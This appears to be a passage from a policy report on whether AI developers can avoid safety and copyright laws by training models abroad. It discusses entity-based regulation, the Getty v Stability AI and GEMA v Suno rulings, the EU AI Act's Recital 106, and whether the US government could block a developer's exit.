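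Whether New York's law applies depends on where the company has offices. If one researcher in Manhattan helps build the model, the state can argue that the company developed it partly in New York. To avoid the law, a company could keep its New York staff off the project, which would be much cheaper than leaving the country.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

A law that applied to the company itself could cover both its products and the work it doesn't release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would apply frontier AI law to a developer based on how much it spends, and regulate its activities as a whole. American financial regulation already works partly this way, because a bank's products change quickly and their safety depends on how the bank is run.

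They mainly object to the compute threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was better at programming than many larger models, but it was almost certainly too small to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reasoning models like this one also perform better when given more computing time to answer a question, and a count of training operations does not capture that.

Compute is hard to measure as well. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count work that is repeated when engineers restart a failed run from a saved copy, and whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Different states could decide differently, and developers could adjust their methods to stay just below the threshold. Training abroad would make the threshold harder to enforce, because the records showing how much compute was used might be on foreign servers.

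Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a different trigger, which would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The money would count whether the company spent it in California or Abu Dhabi. Spending appears in a company's accounts, which regulators can usually get at its headquarters.

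Such a law could deal with risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination. A covered company would report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything it was "training, storing, or deploying", so nobody would have to decide what counted as a new model or a release.

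SB 53 and the RAISE Act already combine the two approaches, since their heaviest duties depend on both training compute and revenue. The compute test may leave gaps. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, all from xAI or OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers often keep their compute secret and outsiders cannot always estimate it.

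A company might respond by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries, each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that cheating would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. But banks deleted their swap guarantees even though the move was obvious, so an AI law would need to count affiliates' spending together from the start, as SB 53 does with revenue.

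The proposal would also be less effective against developers outside the country. Congress could declare that the law covered an Emirati company spending $2 billion a year, but if that company had no American staff, customers or assets, the government would have almost nothing to enforce the law against. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related problem, which is that if dangerous capabilities spread to many small developers, a law aimed at large ones would not cover them. They say they have no very good answer to this.

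An entity-based law would be harder for an American developer to escape, though, because renting chips abroad would no longer help and the company itself would have to leave the United States.

### Getty and the missing evidence

The safety rules above mostly concern what a model can do or how a company manages risk. Copyright law, by contrast, can make the training itself illegal. It has also produced the clearest case so far in which the outcome depended on location.

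Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. British copyright law applies to copying done in Britain, so Getty had to show that the copying happened there, even though Stability AI is a British company. By the trial in 2025, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of this and dropped the claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

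Getty also made a claim that would have worked like a market-access hook. British law forbids people to import or deal in an article they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy of this kind, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

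On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected this. The judge accepted that an "article" could be intangible, as Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But she found that the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, so the model was not a copy of them. A developer could therefore train a model abroad in a way that might be illegal in Britain, then bring it in.

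That part of the ruling may be overturned. In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", saying the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty wins, copyright owners could challenge some foreign-trained models when they are brought into Britain. A win would not revive the claim about training, which Getty withdrew before the High Court decided it (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*).

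In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, reports that the Munich regional court decided it could rule on training that took place in the United States. The court applied American law and found that Suno's training infringed copyright. It also held that the model contained copies of the songs, which contradicts the High Court's reasoning in Getty.

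Suno's location did not protect it from a German court, but it determined which country's law the court applied to the training. A developer that trained in a country with more permissive copyright law might have won on that point.

### Does Recital 106 close the gap?

The EU tried to deal with foreign training in the AI Act. Article 53(1)(c) requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting copyright holders' decisions to opt out of having their work mined for data. Under Recital 106, this applies to every provider on the EU market, regardless of where it trained its model. The stated aim is to stop companies gaining an advantage from "lower copyright standards" elsewhere.

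Quintais doubts that the recital can do this. Recitals explain a law but cannot create duties, and the binding article requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which applies to copying inside the EU. In an example he borrows from the scholar Alexander Peukert, a company trains a model in Japan and then offers it in Europe. Japan's more permissive copyright law governs the copying, so the company has probably not infringed any copyright, even if it ignored every European opt-out.

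Other scholars see the recital as a condition of entering the EU market, based on the Act's general rule that anyone selling a model there must comply. The EU's carbon border charge is such a condition, but lawmakers put it in binding articles, which they could have done for foreign training and did not. Quintais therefore has the stronger case on copyright infringement. It is less clear that the Commission would be barred from fining a company for an inadequate policy, although he thinks that would be unreasonable too. Meta and Google supported the project behind his paper and would both benefit from his reading, though he states that he worked independently.

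Some scholars have suggested a compromise in which the duty would apply only if the developer copied material from servers in the EU. Quintais thinks this would be impractical. Websites often store copies of their pages on servers around the world to make them load faster, so a developer may not know which country a page came from.

The Act's main safety duties are in binding articles, so the doubts about Recital 106 don't apply to them. Those duties are also easier to enforce against a foreign-trained model. An evaluator in Brussels can test whether a model helps people to build weapons. Testing the model is much less likely to show whether its developer respected a copyright opt-out or guarded the weights properly during training.

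### What developers have done so far

There is no well-documented case of a leading developer moving its training abroad to escape a safety law. The best evidence that developers can move training abroad comes from Chinese companies that did so in response to American limits on chip exports.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres across Southeast Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips they could not buy for use in China. They usually leased space from non-Chinese owners. The practice had grown since the United States tightened its limits on chip exports that April. Chinese restrictions on exporting personal data kept some of the work in China. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had stockpiled enough chips to train there. Earlier that year the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers flying to Malaysia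 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers.

These cases show that companies can move training abroad within months without moving their staff or headquarters, but they are weak evidence about how companies would react to a safety law. The chip rule deprived Chinese developers of their most important input, so they gained a great deal by going abroad. SB 53 mostly requires companies to write and publish documents, and avoiding that would save very little compared with the cost of a large training run.

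Developers have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. That would have meant giving up EU customers, because moving the work abroad would not have avoided the Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company had also lobbied to narrow the Act. The final version still placed duties on general-purpose models, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting them.

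OpenAI also warned of departures in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. It said the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but CSIS quotes a different reason from his veto message, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

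In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California over a dispute about charity law. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit and needed state officials' consent to restructure its business. The company denied that it planned to move. Later that month Governor Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety law, and in October the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring with conditions. California's attorney general said that OpenAI had promised to stay in the state. The reported threat may have helped OpenAI negotiate the restructuring, but it did not prevent SB 53 from becoming law.

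Companies can also keep a product out of a strict market without changing the rest of their operations. In 2024 Meta said it would not release some models in the EU because the rules there were unpredictable. European customers went without those models, but Meta did not move its research.

### Could the United States block an exit?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that if a company tried to leave altogether, the president could stop it without asking Congress.

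The US government controls exports of advanced chips, and sending chips out of the country counts as an export even if the owner isn't selling them. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law for responding to foreign threats, to freeze assets and block transactions involving foreigners. A company that moves abroad needs foreign landlords, banks and suppliers, so the government would have many transactions to block.

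Leaving in secret would be almost impossible. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a leading developer would need millions. Hundreds of employees would have to know about the plan. If the company abandoned its chips, the US government could press manufacturers that rely on American technology not to sell it more. It would also lose its American investors and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. Taking the model weights would be illegal, and a powerful model that appeared abroad without a long training run would attract suspicion.

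Redwood Research concludes in an essay that companies should not be able to bargain by threatening to leave. The essay is most convincing about a sudden departure by a whole company. Some recent evidence also suggests that the US government will treat models themselves as controlled exports. According to CSIS, the government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block non-Americans from using its Mythos model and another model, after Mythos had proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities.

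A company might instead leave gradually, placing each new data centre abroad, hiring mostly in London or Singapore, and moving its headquarters last. Redwood Research expects the government to notice and object, and cites a Biden administration rule that made companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. But the Trump administration cancelled that rule, and in 2025 it approved exports of advanced chips to state-backed companies in the Gulf. The government has therefore allowed the first steps of a gradual exit. A company that took only those steps would still be subject to American law, but it could more easily finish the move under a later president.

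The federal government may also not want to block a developer's exit, especially if the developer is only avoiding a state law. The essay argues that it would, because officials of both parties regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security. They might let Nvidia sell chips abroad, since the profits come home, but a departing developer would take its profits with it. This is plausible for a company leaving the country. But the Trump administration opposes many state AI laws and has set up a task force to challenge them in court, as CSIS describes. It would have little reason to stop a developer from leaving California for Texas, or from training in Abu Dhabi to avoid a rule that federal officials disliked.

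Preventing American companies from moving work abroad does nothing about foreign rivals. If a strict American rule made models worse or more expensive, customers could switch to Chinese or European ones. The work would then happen abroad even though no American company had moved. Market-access rules can cover those rivals' sales in the United States. Elsewhere, the government would have to rely on its control of chips.

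The legal argument is also somewhat uncertain. Courts might question whether an American company's own decision to move counts as a threat from abroad, which the emergency law requires. They have also ruled that the law did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. Redwood Research considers that ruling irrelevant because tariffs are taxes, whereas presidents have long used the law to impose restrictions such as blocking transactions.

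According to the essay, the measures probably would not stop individual employees from going abroad with their own money, but those employees probably could not compete using only what they remembered. The United States already limits what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers, so it could try something similar with AI researchers.

### How training compares with ships, trials and mining

| | Ships | Clinical trials | Bitcoin mining | AI training |
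|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes to move | A new registration | Hospitals, patients and local approval | Machines, a building and cheap power | Rented chips and power; staff can stay |
| What outsiders can see | The ship in port, but often not its owner | Trials that companies submit for drug approval | Power use; internet addresses can mislead | Large data centres, but not what the chips are doing |
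| Main suppliers | Insurers, banks and classification societies | Hospitals and doctors, in many countries | Machine makers in China | A few chip designers and manufacturers |
| Where harm arises | Among crews, at sea and on coasts | Among participants, and later among patients | On the host's grid and in the atmosphere | Among users, and wherever a stolen or uncontrolled model can act |

Like cryptocurrency mining, AI training needs chips and electricity, and a developer with access to suitable chips abroad can move a training run even more easily than a miner can move machines. But unlike miners, most developers want to sell to identifiable customers in rich countries, which gives those countries the kind of influence over developers that ports have over ships.

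Training is harder to observe than ships are. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph it, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, a government would need access to the company's records, the cooperation of the data centre's owner, or chips that could report how they were being used.

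AI developers depend on their suppliers more than anyone in the other cases did. The shadow fleet found other insurers, but a developer refused Nvidia's chips has fewer alternatives, at least until Chinese manufacturers can make comparable ones in large numbers. Restrictions on chips also have to cover their use as well as their ownership, since Alibaba and ByteDance could rent chips in Malaysia instead of owning them.

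Moving AI training abroad differs most from moving clinical trials or cryptocurrency mining in where the harm occurs. When a trial moves to India, its risks to participants move too, and when cryptocurrency miners moved from China to Kazakhstan, the power cuts that followed did not affect China. A dangerous AI model could hurt people in the home country whether its developer sold it there, kept it in a laboratory abroad or lost it to thieves. In this respect AI training is closer to gain-of-function research, but a stolen model could spread faster than a virus because a thief can copy its weights to another country within hours.
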